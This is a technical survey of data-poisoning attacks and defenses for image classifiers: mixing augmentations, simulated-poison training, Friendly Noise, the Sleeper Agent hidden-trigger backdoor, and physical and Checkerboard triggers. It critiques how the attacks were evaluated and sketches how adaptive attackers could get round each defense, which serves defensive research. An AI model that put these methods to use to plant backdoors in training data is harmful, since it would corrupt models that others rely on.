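$$\tilde{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \tilde{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1 .$$

Each label $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other class. If an image is 70% truck and 30% deer, the network learns to assign probability 0.7 to "truck" and 0.3 to "deer". Borgnia and colleagues drew the weights so that every possible combination was equally likely.

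CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. Let $M$ be a mask that is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 everywhere else, and let $\odot$ stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Then

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j .$$

The box is $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times as wide and as high as the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its area. On a 32×32 image with $\lambda=0.75$, the box measures 16×16 pixels and the pasted image supplies a quarter of the label. Cutout leaves the box black and keeps the original label, so $\tilde{x}=M\odot x_i$ and $\tilde{y}=y_i$.

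MaxUp builds on another augmentation. For each image, it generates $m$ augmented versions $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_m$ and trains on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le m}\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x}_j,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

MaxUp resembles adversarial training, but it chooses the worst of several random changes to an image instead of searching for the worst possible one. Borgnia and colleagues used four cutouts per image.

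Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues had two reasons to expect mixing to stop poisons. A targeted poison has to make the network mislabel one image while it still labels similar images correctly, which requires a small, oddly shaped region of wrong labels around the target. Mixup trains the network to change its answer gradually between one image and another, which leaves less room for such regions. *DP-InstaHide* (2021), the extended version of their work, adds that mixing dilutes the poisons, since the other images in a blend are probably clean.

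If 1% of the images are poisons and the program averages images four at a time with equal weights, about 3.9% of the blends contain a poison. Each poison's perturbation shrinks to a quarter, from 16/255 to 4/255. Mixing therefore spreads a weaker perturbation over more training examples rather than removing it.

In the four-pixel example, the perturbation $(1,-1,1,-1)$ scored 8, and a one-pixel shift changed the score to −8. Blending the image half-and-half with a clean one reduces the perturbation's contribution to 4, and so does cutting out the last two pixels. Mixing can weaken this perturbation but never reverse its effect. The perturbation remains the attacker's best choice however often the victim mixes, so in a linear model the attacker gains nothing by optimizing the perturbation through the mixing.

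In a deep network, a blended image can activate different features than the original does, and training on blends changes the network's weights. An attacker who expects mixing can train the surrogate on mixed images so that its weights resemble the victim's. The attacker can also mix images while optimizing the poisons, just as Witches' Brew applies crops and flips during optimization.

### The results

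The experiment used the Witches' Brew set-up of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 16/255. All the victims used ordinary crops and flips, and most added one stronger augmentation. Borgnia and colleagues report averages over 20 runs, each with a new random target and label and one newly trained victim.

| Victim's added augmentation | Success, uninformed attacker | Success, informed attacker | Clean accuracy |
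|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

Four-way mixup looks like an almost complete defense against the uninformed attacker, who succeeded in 1 of 20 runs. An attacker who knew about the mixup succeeded in 11 of 20. This is the clearest effect of the attacker's knowledge in the table, since a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

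The informed attacker succeeded least often against MaxUp, in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 without added augmentation. With so few runs, the true rate against MaxUp could be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. MaxUp also had the lowest clean accuracy, 6 points below the baseline, and four-way mixup was 4.6 points below. The paper's title promises a defense without an accuracy tradeoff, but the informed attacker succeeded at least 60% of the time against the augmentations that lowered accuracy by less than a point.

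Some of the averages cannot come from 20 runs with one victim each, which would always give a multiple of 5%. The informed attacker's 81.25% against cutout matches 13 successes in 16. Borgnia and colleagues later gave the mixup figure as 72.73%, which matches 8 in 11, and the uninformed attacker's figure against MaxUp as 5.26%, which matches 1 in 19. Some runs may have failed or been left out. If the mixup figure comes from 11 runs, its standard error is about 13 percentage points.

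The two versions also differ on the mixing weights, which are described as random in the first and equal in the second, though both appear to report the same experiments. This matters to an attacker because equal two-way weights always halve the perturbation, while random weights sometimes leave it almost intact.

### What the informed attacker knew and did

The 2020 paper describes one adaptation, in which the attacker trained the surrogate with the victim's augmentation and then computed the poisons on that surrogate. The paper doesn't describe mixing the poisons with other images during the optimization.

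Two other sources suggest the same. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that their poison optimization included flips and crops at every step. For CutMix and MaxUp, it reports only that they created the poisons on a clean model trained with the same augmentation. The guide to the public code library *data poisoning* presents the mixing methods as defense options. It names a special attack recipe for differentially private training but none for mixing.

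So the informed attacker probably made only half of the possible adaptation. *DP-InstaHide* does mention an "improved adaptive attack" in its experiments on mixup with added noise, but doesn't explain the improvement.

Mixing poses no technical obstacle to an attacker who expects it. Mixup multiplies the perturbation by $\lambda$, so the attacker multiplies the gradient by $\lambda$ during backpropagation. CutMix multiplies both by the mask. The attacker would draw clean partner images, combine them with the poisons, mix the labels in the same proportions and average over many draws. For MaxUp, the attacker could draw four cutouts at each step and keep the one with the highest loss on the surrogate. The victim would sometimes select a different cutout, because its model's weights differ from the surrogate's.

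This also makes the comparison with other defenses uneven. Mixing looks better partly because the attacker did less to overcome it. Against differentially private training, Borgnia and colleagues used the stronger attack from Witches' Brew, which simulates the victim's random noise while optimizing the poisons. At the higher of two noise levels, where clean accuracy was 81.62%, knowing about the defense raised the attack's success rate from 1% to 40%.

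### Why CutMix seemed to get stronger

The attack succeeded against CutMix 75% of the time when the attacker didn't expect it and 60% of the time when they did. An attacker who expects CutMix can still release the original poisons, so expecting it can't make the best available attack weaker. The best known attack on CutMix in this experiment therefore succeeded at least 75% of the time, and the 60% reflects a poor adaptation or an unlucky set of runs.

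Chance alone could explain the drop. With 20 runs, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is almost 15 points, about as large as the drop. Reliably distinguishing 75% from 60% would take about 150 runs of each attack. The guide to *data poisoning* notes that results vary a lot between easy and hard targets, and describes 10 to 20 cases as "probably the absolute minimum".

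Borgnia and colleagues offer another explanation. Mixup keeps the whole perturbation in the blended image but makes it fainter. CutMix removes part of it, and even an attacker who expects CutMix can't know where the cut will fall. They conclude that CutMix is the better defense against an informed attacker, since its 60% is lower than mixup's 72%.

However, the uninformed attacker can't predict the location of the cut either, so that can't explain why the informed one did worse. A poison can also survive an unknown location. The attacker in Witches' Brew didn't know where each crop would fall, and dealt with that by averaging over random crops. CutMix may still be harder to overcome, because it can remove much more of the image than a four-pixel shift. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, since the attacker doesn't seem to have averaged over cuts.

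Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting, for each image, the one that does the most damage. Reporting results this way would have avoided the problem. If both versions of the attack on CutMix had faced the same 20 targets, their combined success rate would be between 75% and 100%. Even 75%, or 15 successes in 20, is too close to the 18 in 20 without CutMix to show that CutMix gave any protection. The informed attacker's results against ordinary mixup and cutout are also statistically indistinguishable from that baseline.

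### Mixing against other poisons

CutMix did much better against backdoors with a visible trigger. Borgnia and colleagues put a random 4×4-pixel patch on training images from one class and tested whether the patch made the trained model assign images from another class to the first. With a tenth of the class patched, CutMix lowered the attack success rate from 45.6% to 7.0%, and mixup lowered it to 23.9%. With the whole class patched, CutMix lowered it from 98.3% to 14.1%, but mixup had no effect.

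CutMix can cut the patch apart or cover it. It also creates images that show part of the patched class without the patch, so the network has to learn what the class itself looks like. CutMix restored clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2% even when every image in the class carried the patch. Mixup leaves a faint patch in every blend that includes the class, so the network can keep relying on it.

Mixing also worked well against some older clean-label attacks. Both mixup and CutMix reduced the success rate of feature collision from 80% to 5%. They did less against convex polytope, whose success rate fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. On ImageNet, mixup reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%, over ten trials.

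No attacker in these additional tests is reported to have planned for the mixing. An attacker expecting CutMix could, for example, scatter several copies of the trigger across each image so that one usually survives. The results show that mixing is a good defense against existing poisons, but not how well it would work against a backdoor designed to withstand it.

### What a fair test requires

Research on perturbed test inputs had already gone through a similar phase. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses using only well-known techniques. The earlier evaluations had failed because their designers hadn't fitted those techniques to each defense. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an older defense without considering how the new defense differed.

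Tramèr and colleagues advise that an attacker should optimize through the whole defense, including any step that alters the image before the network sees it. This advice applies directly to mixing augmentations. One of the thirteen defenses they attacked, Mixup Inference, blended test images with others before classifying them, and this was the only one of their six themes that they listed for it. By this standard, a test is incomplete if it changes the surrogate but leaves the mixing out of the poison optimization.

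Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work and checking that lowering its loss brings the attacker closer to the goal. If it doesn't, even a perfect optimizer will fail and the defense will look strong. For gradient matching, this means checking that a better match on the surrogate leads to more misclassified targets after training. Such checks require judgment about each defense, and the researchers argue that nobody can automate them.

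*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that poisoning defenses can also fail against an attacker who expects them. Many defenses of the time were data sanitization methods, which look for unusual training examples and delete them before training. The paper studied five of them with simple linear classifiers. None of the existing poisoning attacks it tested could get past the defenses, but three new attacks designed with the defenses in mind could each evade a broad range of them. With 3% poisoned data added, the new attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

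One defense deleted any example far from its fifth-nearest neighbor, on the assumption that poisons would be isolated. Koh and colleagues evaded it by placing their poisons close together. If an attacker adds six identical examples, each has five neighbors at distance zero, so the detector keeps all six. For detectors that clustering couldn't evade, such as those that measure distance from the center of a class, they added the detector's rule to the optimization as a constraint, so the attacker searched only among poisons that would pass.

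Koh and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker that saw the clean training data and the test set. Its poisons were also new examples without the tight pixel bounds of clean-label attacks, so the exact error rates are weak evidence about image mixing. But the pattern is the same as in the four-way mixup result, and Koh and colleagues warned that testing only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

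Testing an attack on a finished model takes seconds, whereas every trial of a from-scratch poison requires training a new victim. This helps explain why poisoning papers often report 20 trials or fewer. It also means that thorough adaptive attacks take a lot of compute, so weak adaptive attacks are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Training on simulated poisons

Some defenders took the informed attacker as their starting point. Geiping and colleagues extended adversarial training to poisoning: the victim creates its own poisons during training and learns to classify correctly in spite of them. Ideally, the victim would solve

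$$\max_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)}\Big[\min_{x_p}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(x_p+\Delta)),\,y_t\big)\Big].$$

The inner minimum simulates an attacker who chooses poisons $x_p$ to make the network give a target $x_t$ the wrong label $y_t$. The outer maximum represents the defender, who alters the same training images by $\Delta$ to make that label unlikely. The defender doesn't know which target a real attacker has chosen, so the formula averages over many possible targets.

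In practice, the training program approximates this for each batch:

1. It splits the batch at random into simulated poisons and simulated targets. With the strongest setting, three quarters of the images become poisons, or about 96 in a batch of 128.
2. It gives the targets a wrong label, choosing the label that is most common among the poisons.
3. It runs five steps of gradient matching to perturb the poisons, using the network's current weights.
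4. It puts the two parts back together and trains on all the images with their original labels.

A real attacker takes about 250 optimization steps on a surrogate network. The defender takes five, but on the actual network, which makes its simulated poisons more effective. A defender that trains only on poisons someone else computed on another network loses this advantage.

Mixing augmentations are special cases of this method. If the simulated attacker uses watermarking, which lays a faint copy of the target over each poison, training against it amounts to mixup. If the attacker pastes on a plain gray patch, the defense becomes cutout. If the patch comes from another training image and the program adjusts the label, the defense becomes CutMix. On this view, each augmentation protects best against poisons that resemble the changes it makes.

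The table shows the strongest setting, with simulated gradient matching as the defense against several different attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Real attack | What the victim trains | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | whole network, fine-tuned | 80% | 8.33% |
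| Bullseye polytope | last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Feature collision | last layer only | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer only | 55.59% | 3.32% |

The defense also worked against attacks it hadn't simulated. In the from-scratch test against gradient matching, it reduced clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Milder settings can fail. When the defense poisoned a quarter of each batch and only the last layer was retrained, bullseye polytope still succeeded 90% of the time.

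For the adaptive test, the attacker trained the surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim, then optimized the poisons on it. Geiping and colleagues also simulated the defense during the poison optimization, but this weakened the attack. They attribute this to gradient masking, where the defense makes the attacker's gradients too uninformative to guide the optimization.

That test is more thorough than the one of CutMix, but a better attack might still succeed. A failed optimization shows only that one optimizer couldn't find a good poison, and attacks on trained models have often succeeded after researchers replaced the gradient or changed the search method. The team couldn't adapt MetaPoison at all, because they downloaded its poisons ready-made. To save computation, they ran each of the other attacks from a single starting point, while the original Witches' Brew tried eight.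 No successes in 20 trials is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

The choice of simulated attack matters too. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training on weak attacks fails against strong ones. Geiping and colleagues saw something similar with visible backdoor patches. Training with patches of random noise lowered the success rate of a noise trigger from 69.89% to 29.77%, but a Firefox logo trigger still worked 66.06% of the time. CutMix, which uses patches from other images, lowered both success rates to about 26% and took no extra training time.

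### Friendly Noise

Simulating poisons is slow. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed a faster way to disrupt them. They observed that a poison that closely imitates the target's gradient usually sits at a small, sharp peak in the training loss, so changing its pixels slightly can ruin the match. Their defense therefore adds as much noise to each training image as it can without spoiling the image for normal training.

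After five epochs, the victim computes a fixed "friendly" perturbation $\nu_i$ for each image:

$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty\le\zeta}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\nu)\,\|\,F(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\nu\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the network's predicted probabilities. The second rewards larger noise. $\lambda$ controls the balance between them, and $\zeta$ caps the change to any pixel. Most of the noise ends up in parts of the image where it has little effect on the predictions. To cover the remaining parts, the victim adds fresh random noise each time it uses the image. In FRIENDS-B, this random noise raises or lowers every pixel value by 16/255.

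This version reduced the success of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 0% over 20 poisoned datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.52%, and training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for simulated poisons in the same test. The friendly noise alone left a 10% success rate, and stronger random noise alone left 0% to 5%. Two of the three kinds of random noise tested lowered accuracy by about four points, but the third, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, gave 0% success with 91.61% accuracy, about the same as the full defense. When the victim retrained only the last layer, bullseye polytope still succeeded 35% of the time against the defense, and accuracy dropped from 92.13% to 79.35%.

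Liu and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can't plan for the random noise. If each of an image's $p$ values can go up or down, there are $2^p$ possible noise patterns. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, so it has more than $10^{924}$ possible patterns, and the victim draws a new one every time.

How hard Friendly Noise is to overcome depends on how much of the poison's effect remains under typical noise. The number of possible patterns is a poor measure of that difficulty, because expectation over transformation needs only a sample of the possibilities. This is why it worked for the 3D-printed turtle despite infinitely many camera angles.

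Liu and colleagues did test this by adapting Sleeper Agent, a gradient-matching backdoor attack described in the next section. They added random noise to the augmentation inside its poison optimization, a step that seems to be missing from the CutMix experiment. In a second version, they also added friendly noise saved from earlier training runs. Each figure below is an average over 24 poisoned datasets, with its reported margin of error.

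| Attacker plans for | Success, undefended victim | Success, victim with FRIENDS-B |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary augmentation only | 83.48% ± 7.58 | 21.52% ± 8.39 |
| random noise as well | 80.25% ± 8.13 | 31.05% ± 9.45 |
| random and friendly noise as well | 79.08% ± 8.30 | 30.50% ± 9.40 |

Planning for the noise raised the attacker's success rate by about nine points against the defended victim and lowered it only slightly against an undefended one. Liu and colleagues conclude from the overlapping margins that adaptive attacks cannot break the defense, but the data support only a weaker conclusion. If the margins are standard errors, the true gain could be zero or more than 30 points, and even the unadapted attack succeeded about a fifth of the time. They report this adaptive test only for Sleeper Agent, so the 0% for gradient matching comes from an attacker who didn't plan for the noise.

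Later papers have used Friendly Noise as a baseline. *HINT* (2023), which also defends by perturbing the training images, compares its results with those of Friendly Noise and of Yang and colleagues' method, which drops isolated examples. There doesn't seem to be a well-known attack designed specifically against Friendly Noise or training on simulated poisons, possibly because few people have tried to build one.

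Attackers may still have considerable room to improve. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) found that cleaning the training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can remove noise, made the leading clean-label attacks ineffective. The paper argues that current attacks don't fully use the 16/255 perturbation bound, and that researchers should look for worst-case attacks that still succeed against the denoising.

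## Sleeper Agent: a hidden-trigger backdoor that survives augmented training

Witches' Brew makes a model misclassify one image that the attacker picked in advance. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts gradient matching to backdoors, so that a small colored patch changes the model's prediction for most images of a class, including images the attacker has never seen. As in Witches' Brew, the attacker applies random crops and flips while optimizing the poisons.

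Most backdoor attacks put the trigger on training images, where a reviewer might notice the same odd patch on many pictures. A hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the trigger out of the training set. The attacker makes faint changes to some correctly labeled training images, and the trigger first appears on a test image. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 16 attacks in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered pixels but kept the correct label.

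The first hidden-trigger attack, by Saha and colleagues in 2020, relied on feature collision and worked only when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew. When Souri and colleagues tried it on three architectures trained from scratch, it succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent.

Because the hidden trigger isn't in the training set, the victim's crops and flips change the perturbations on the poisons but not the trigger.

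### How the attack works

The attacker picks a source class, a target class and a patch $p$. The finished model might, for example, recognize dogs correctly but label any dog that carries the patch as a cat. If $y_t$ is the target label and $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are training images from the source class, the adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_k+p,\theta),\,y_t\big),$$

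where $x_k+p$ stands for the image with the patch pasted on. This average replaces the single mislabeled target in Witches' Brew. The attacker then perturbs images from the target class, here cats, until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, using the same cosine objective. The cats keep their correct label and never carry the patch. Training on them nevertheless pushes the network towards calling patched dogs cats.

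On its own, this version of the attack is fairly weak. Souri and colleagues strengthened it in three ways.

Sleeper Agent poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients on the surrogate, whereas Witches' Brew picks the images to poison at random. The cosine objective ignores the length of a gradient, but a poison with a tiny gradient hardly moves the victim's weights, however well its direction matches the one the attacker wants. Images that the network already classifies confidently have tiny gradients. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score is $q-1$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives that class. Its size is 0.01 at $q=0.99$ and 0.4 at $q=0.6$.

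Sleeper Agent also retrains the surrogate during the optimization. Witches' Brew computes its poisons on a network trained on clean data, but the victim trains on poisoned data and ends up with different weights. Sleeper Agent runs 250 optimization steps and retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset after steps 50, 100, 150 and 200. On CIFAR-10, each training run of the surrogate takes 40 epochs, so the attacker needs about 200 epochs, compared with 40 without retraining.

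Finally, Sleeper Agent pasted the patch at random positions on the source images. This applies expectation over transformation to the trigger, as the random crops and flips apply it to the poisons.

### What each part contributes

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons (1% of the training set), a perturbation bound of 16/255 and a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim. The patch measured 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the image. Souri and colleagues chose the source and target classes at random for each run. They measured success as the share of patched source-class test images that the victim classified as the target class.

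| Patch position | Surrogate retrained | Images chosen by gradient | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom-right corner | no | no | 19.25% | 3.01 |
| random | no | no | 33.95% | 4.57 |
| random | yes | no | 59.42% | 5.78 |
| random | no | yes | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| random | yes | yes | 85.27% | 5.90 |

Souri and colleagues don't explain why random placement helped. Varying the position may keep the poisons from fitting one corner too closely. A patch near the middle also covers part of the object, which makes the original class harder to recognize. They also don't state where the patch sat on the test images for each row, so the first two rows may differ in how the attack was tested as well as in the attack itself.

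The Sleeper Agent ablation never tests the attack without differentiable augmentation. Souri and colleagues justify using it by citing the Witches' Brew experiments. Their own results show that a backdoor can survive training with crops and flips, but not how much of that survival comes from augmenting the poisons while crafting them. Retraining the surrogate may account for some of it. The surrogate apparently trained with the same crops and flips as the victim, so its weights would already reflect how a network responds to augmented poisons.

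The backdoor barely affected ordinary accuracy, which was 92.16% with the poisons and 92.31% without them. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in most trials, but a few failures pulled the average down to 85%. Souri and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the choice of classes, since some contain large objects that dominate the image even with a patch on it.

The attack needs enough poisons and a large enough perturbation bound. Success fell to 24.71% with 50 poisons instead of 500, and was 37.32% with 500 poisons but a bound of 8/255. The attack also worked less well when the victim's architecture differed from the one used to compute the poisons. Poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 29.10% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against VGG11. Computing them on several networks, none with the victim's architecture, raised these figures to 42.40% and 55.28%.

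On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training set with perturbations bounded by 16/255 and used a patch that covered less than 2% of the picture. The attack succeeded on 44% of patched images with a ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNetV2. Without retraining, the ResNet-18 success rate was 22%. Victim training again used only flips and mild crops, so the test doesn't cover the heavier augmentation common on ImageNet.

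Later papers report lower success rates for Sleeper Agent. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 61.3% on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, and 0.70% with 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255 on one fixed pair of classes. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.21% across six small datasets. One was a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class and 20 poisons in total. The poisons made up 2% of that dataset, twice the original budget, but Sleeper Agent seems to need hundreds of poisons whatever share of the data they make up.

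### Mixup and adversarial training

Souri and colleagues also tested the attack on a victim who trained with mixup. The attack's success rate fell from 85.27% to 69.75%, with a standard error of 10.77 on the lower figure, and clean accuracy was 91.32%. The 15.5-point drop has a standard error of about 12, so chance alone could explain it. They describe only crops and flips in the poison optimization, so the attacker apparently hadn't planned for mixup.

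Mixup did more against Witches' Brew than against Sleeper Agent, halving the success rate of an attacker who didn't expect it. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because success is measured over patched images for Sleeper Agent and over trials for Witches' Brew. One plausible reason for a difference is that a targeted poison has to change the model's answer for only one image, while a backdoor relies on a broader rule that covers every patched image in a class. Training on blended images may not remove such a rule as easily.

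Sleeper Agent survives mixup, but Friendly Noise cut its success by about three quarters, using random noise that changes each pixel by as much as the poison can. The attack's designers planned for neither, so how much an unplanned augmentation weakens it depends heavily on which one the victim uses. Souri and colleagues didn't test four-way mixup, CutMix or MaxUp.

Adversarial training reduced success further than mixup, to 52.83%, and lowered clean accuracy to 88.63%. The trainer could change each pixel by at most 4/255, a quarter of the attacker's limit. A larger bound might stop more attacks but would probably lower clean accuracy further. The attacker made no reported attempt to adapt to the defense, so one who did might succeed more often.

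Differentially private training was the most effective of the training changes tested. It lowered the attack's success rate to 13.14%, but clean accuracy fell to 70%, which few users would accept.

### The trigger has to survive too

Even if the poisons survive training, the backdoor fails when the network doesn't recognize the trigger in the test image. The trigger patch may appear in a photo at an unexpected size or angle, and software may resize or crop the photo before the network classifies it.

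Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested how sensitive an ordinary trigger is to changes in position and brightness. They stamped a 3×3 black-and-gray square in the corner of some CIFAR-10 images, changed those images' labels and trained a model on the result. The backdoor worked every time when the square was in the same place on the test image. Moving it two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening the square also weakened the backdoor, but brightening it made little difference.

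This suggested a defense that takes little compute: transforming every test image before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried mirroring the image, and a method called ShrinkPad that shrinks the image by a few pixels and restores its size by adding black borders at random. They then tested enhanced attacks, in which each poisoned image is randomly mirrored and put through a random ShrinkPad before training. The table gives success rates for VGG-19.

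| Attack | Test image unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Square patch, enhanced | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended-in image | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended-in image, enhanced | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor, enhanced | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

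Shrinking images by four pixels stopped almost all attacks when the attacker didn't expect it, but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. It stopped almost none when the attacker planned for it. Mirroring images never stopped the clean-label backdoor, because its trigger is symmetric.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a longer account of the same work, define a trigger's robustness to a transformation $T$ as the attack success rate after $T$:

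$$R_T(S)=\Pr\big[C(T(S(x)))=y_t\;\big|\;y\neq y_t\big].$$

Here $S$ stamps the trigger on an image $x$ whose true label is $y$, and $C$ is the victim's classifier. The enhanced attack minimizes the average training loss over random transformations, drawing one at a time for each poisoned image. This again uses expectation over transformation, but the average now shapes the network's weights instead of the pixels.

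The test favored the attacker, since the defender used the same two transformations and shrank images no more than the attacker had planned for. Li and colleagues also assumed that the user doesn't fully control training, so the attacker can keep transforming the poisons as training proceeds. An attacker who only supplies data would have to release images that already show the trigger in many positions.

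When a backdoor's trigger appears in the poisoned images, a victim who trains with flips and shifts may help the attacker, because these augmentations move the trigger around and teach the network to recognize it in more places. Sleeper Agent's trigger isn't in the training data, so its attacker has to cover the possible positions during the optimization by placing the patch at random locations. Souri and colleagues didn't report tests with shrunken or photographed patches.

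Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The enhanced square worked in every photograph and the ordinary one failed, but they tested only a handful of images. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) applied the same approach to changes in distance, angle and lighting. Most physical backdoors of this period relied on changed labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) extended them to correctly labeled poisons in face and animal recognition.

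A transformation can itself be the trigger. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a backdoor that responds only to images rotated to a particular angle. Random rotation during training should weaken this backdoor, because the network would see many correctly labeled images at that angle.

### Newer clean-label backdoors

Yang, Huang and colleagues dropped the optimization. Their Checkerboard attack adds the same pattern to a few images of the target class, raising and lowering alternate pixels by a fixed amount. The faint pattern is itself the trigger, so this isn't a hidden-trigger attack. With 20 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and a bound of 10/255, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained with standard spatial augmentation. With a single poison, it succeeded 74.41% of the time.

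This is surprising because a one-pixel shift reverses a checkerboard, just as it reversed the alternating perturbation in the four-pixel example. That perturbation was tuned to fixed weights, but the victim's network learns the checkerboard during training. If the victim shifts images at random, the network trains on both the original pattern and its reverse with the target label, and can learn to respond to either.

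Blurring is more of a threat, because averaging neighboring pixels erases the pattern before the network receives it. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested three strengths of Gaussian blur, where a larger $\sigma$ spreads each pixel further. They then adapted the attack to use 2×2-pixel squares and 100 poisons. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Trigger | Poisons | Blur, σ = 0.5 | Blur, σ = 1 | Blur, σ = 2 |
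|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-pixel squares | 20 | 95.97% | 0.67% | 0.85% |
| 2×2 squares | 100 | 43.50% | 70.84% | 51.31% |
| 2×2 squares, twice as strong at test time | 100 | 90.91% | 99.84% | 98.42% |

Stronger blur almost eliminated the original attack and lowered clean accuracy by only one or two points. The coarser trigger restored much of the attack's success, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the trigger's shape from that of the extra poisons. Under weak blur, the coarse trigger did worse than the fine one despite having five times as many poisons, so the attacker has to guess how strongly the victim will blur the images. The dataset owners in *Data Taggants* similarly had to guess the trainer's augmentation recipe.

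Heavy JPEG compression was harder to overcome. At a quality setting of 50, the coarse trigger succeeded only 3.10% of the time at its original strength and 52.67% when the attacker doubled its strength at test time. This compression lowered clean accuracy to just under 90%.

Blur and compression are fixed processing steps, so these tests don't show how well the attack would survive heavy random augmentation. Yang, Huang and colleagues also ran 19 published backdoor defenses against Checkerboard, but neither mixup nor CutMix was among them. Testing CutMix would be informative because it worked well against the small visible patches that Borgnia and colleagues tested, whereas a checkerboard fills the whole image, so any piece that remains still carries the trigger.

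Li and Gao (2025), in *A Robust Attack*, tested a backdoor under random augmentation. Their trigger is a ghost image, made by shifting a picture slightly and blending the shifted copy back into the original. A crop moves the picture and its ghost together, so the offset between them stays the same. Under random combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time, compared with about 20% for three older attacks and about 43% for a fourth.

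However, the evidence for the clean-label version is weak. That version poisoned most of the target class (Li and Gao give the share as 70% in one place and 90% in another), while the older attacks they compared it with poisoned only 1% of the data. A network has many more chances to learn a trigger that appears on most of a class's images.

In the attack by Xiang and colleagues, the victim augments a small dataset with pictures from an image generator, and the attacker poisons some of those pictures. Triggers made of pixel changes mostly failed in this setting. The team instead altered the generator's latent representation, the compressed description from which it produces the final picture. With a fifth of the target class poisoned, this attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average across the six datasets, compared with 25.31% for the best earlier attack. When 20 people tried to pick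 the poisoned picture out of five, they were wrong about 80% of the time, the same as guessing.

Xiang and colleagues then cleaned the training images with a diffusion model, a kind of defense that had made leading clean-label attacks ineffective in earlier work. The attack's success rate fell from 98.27% to 78.28% on the small version of CIFAR-10, and from 72.44% to 51.20% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The drop was modest, possibly because the attacker creates the trigger inside a diffusion model, so the poisoned images already look like a diffusion model's normal output. These poisons have no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, so they are hard to compare with attacks limited to 16/255.

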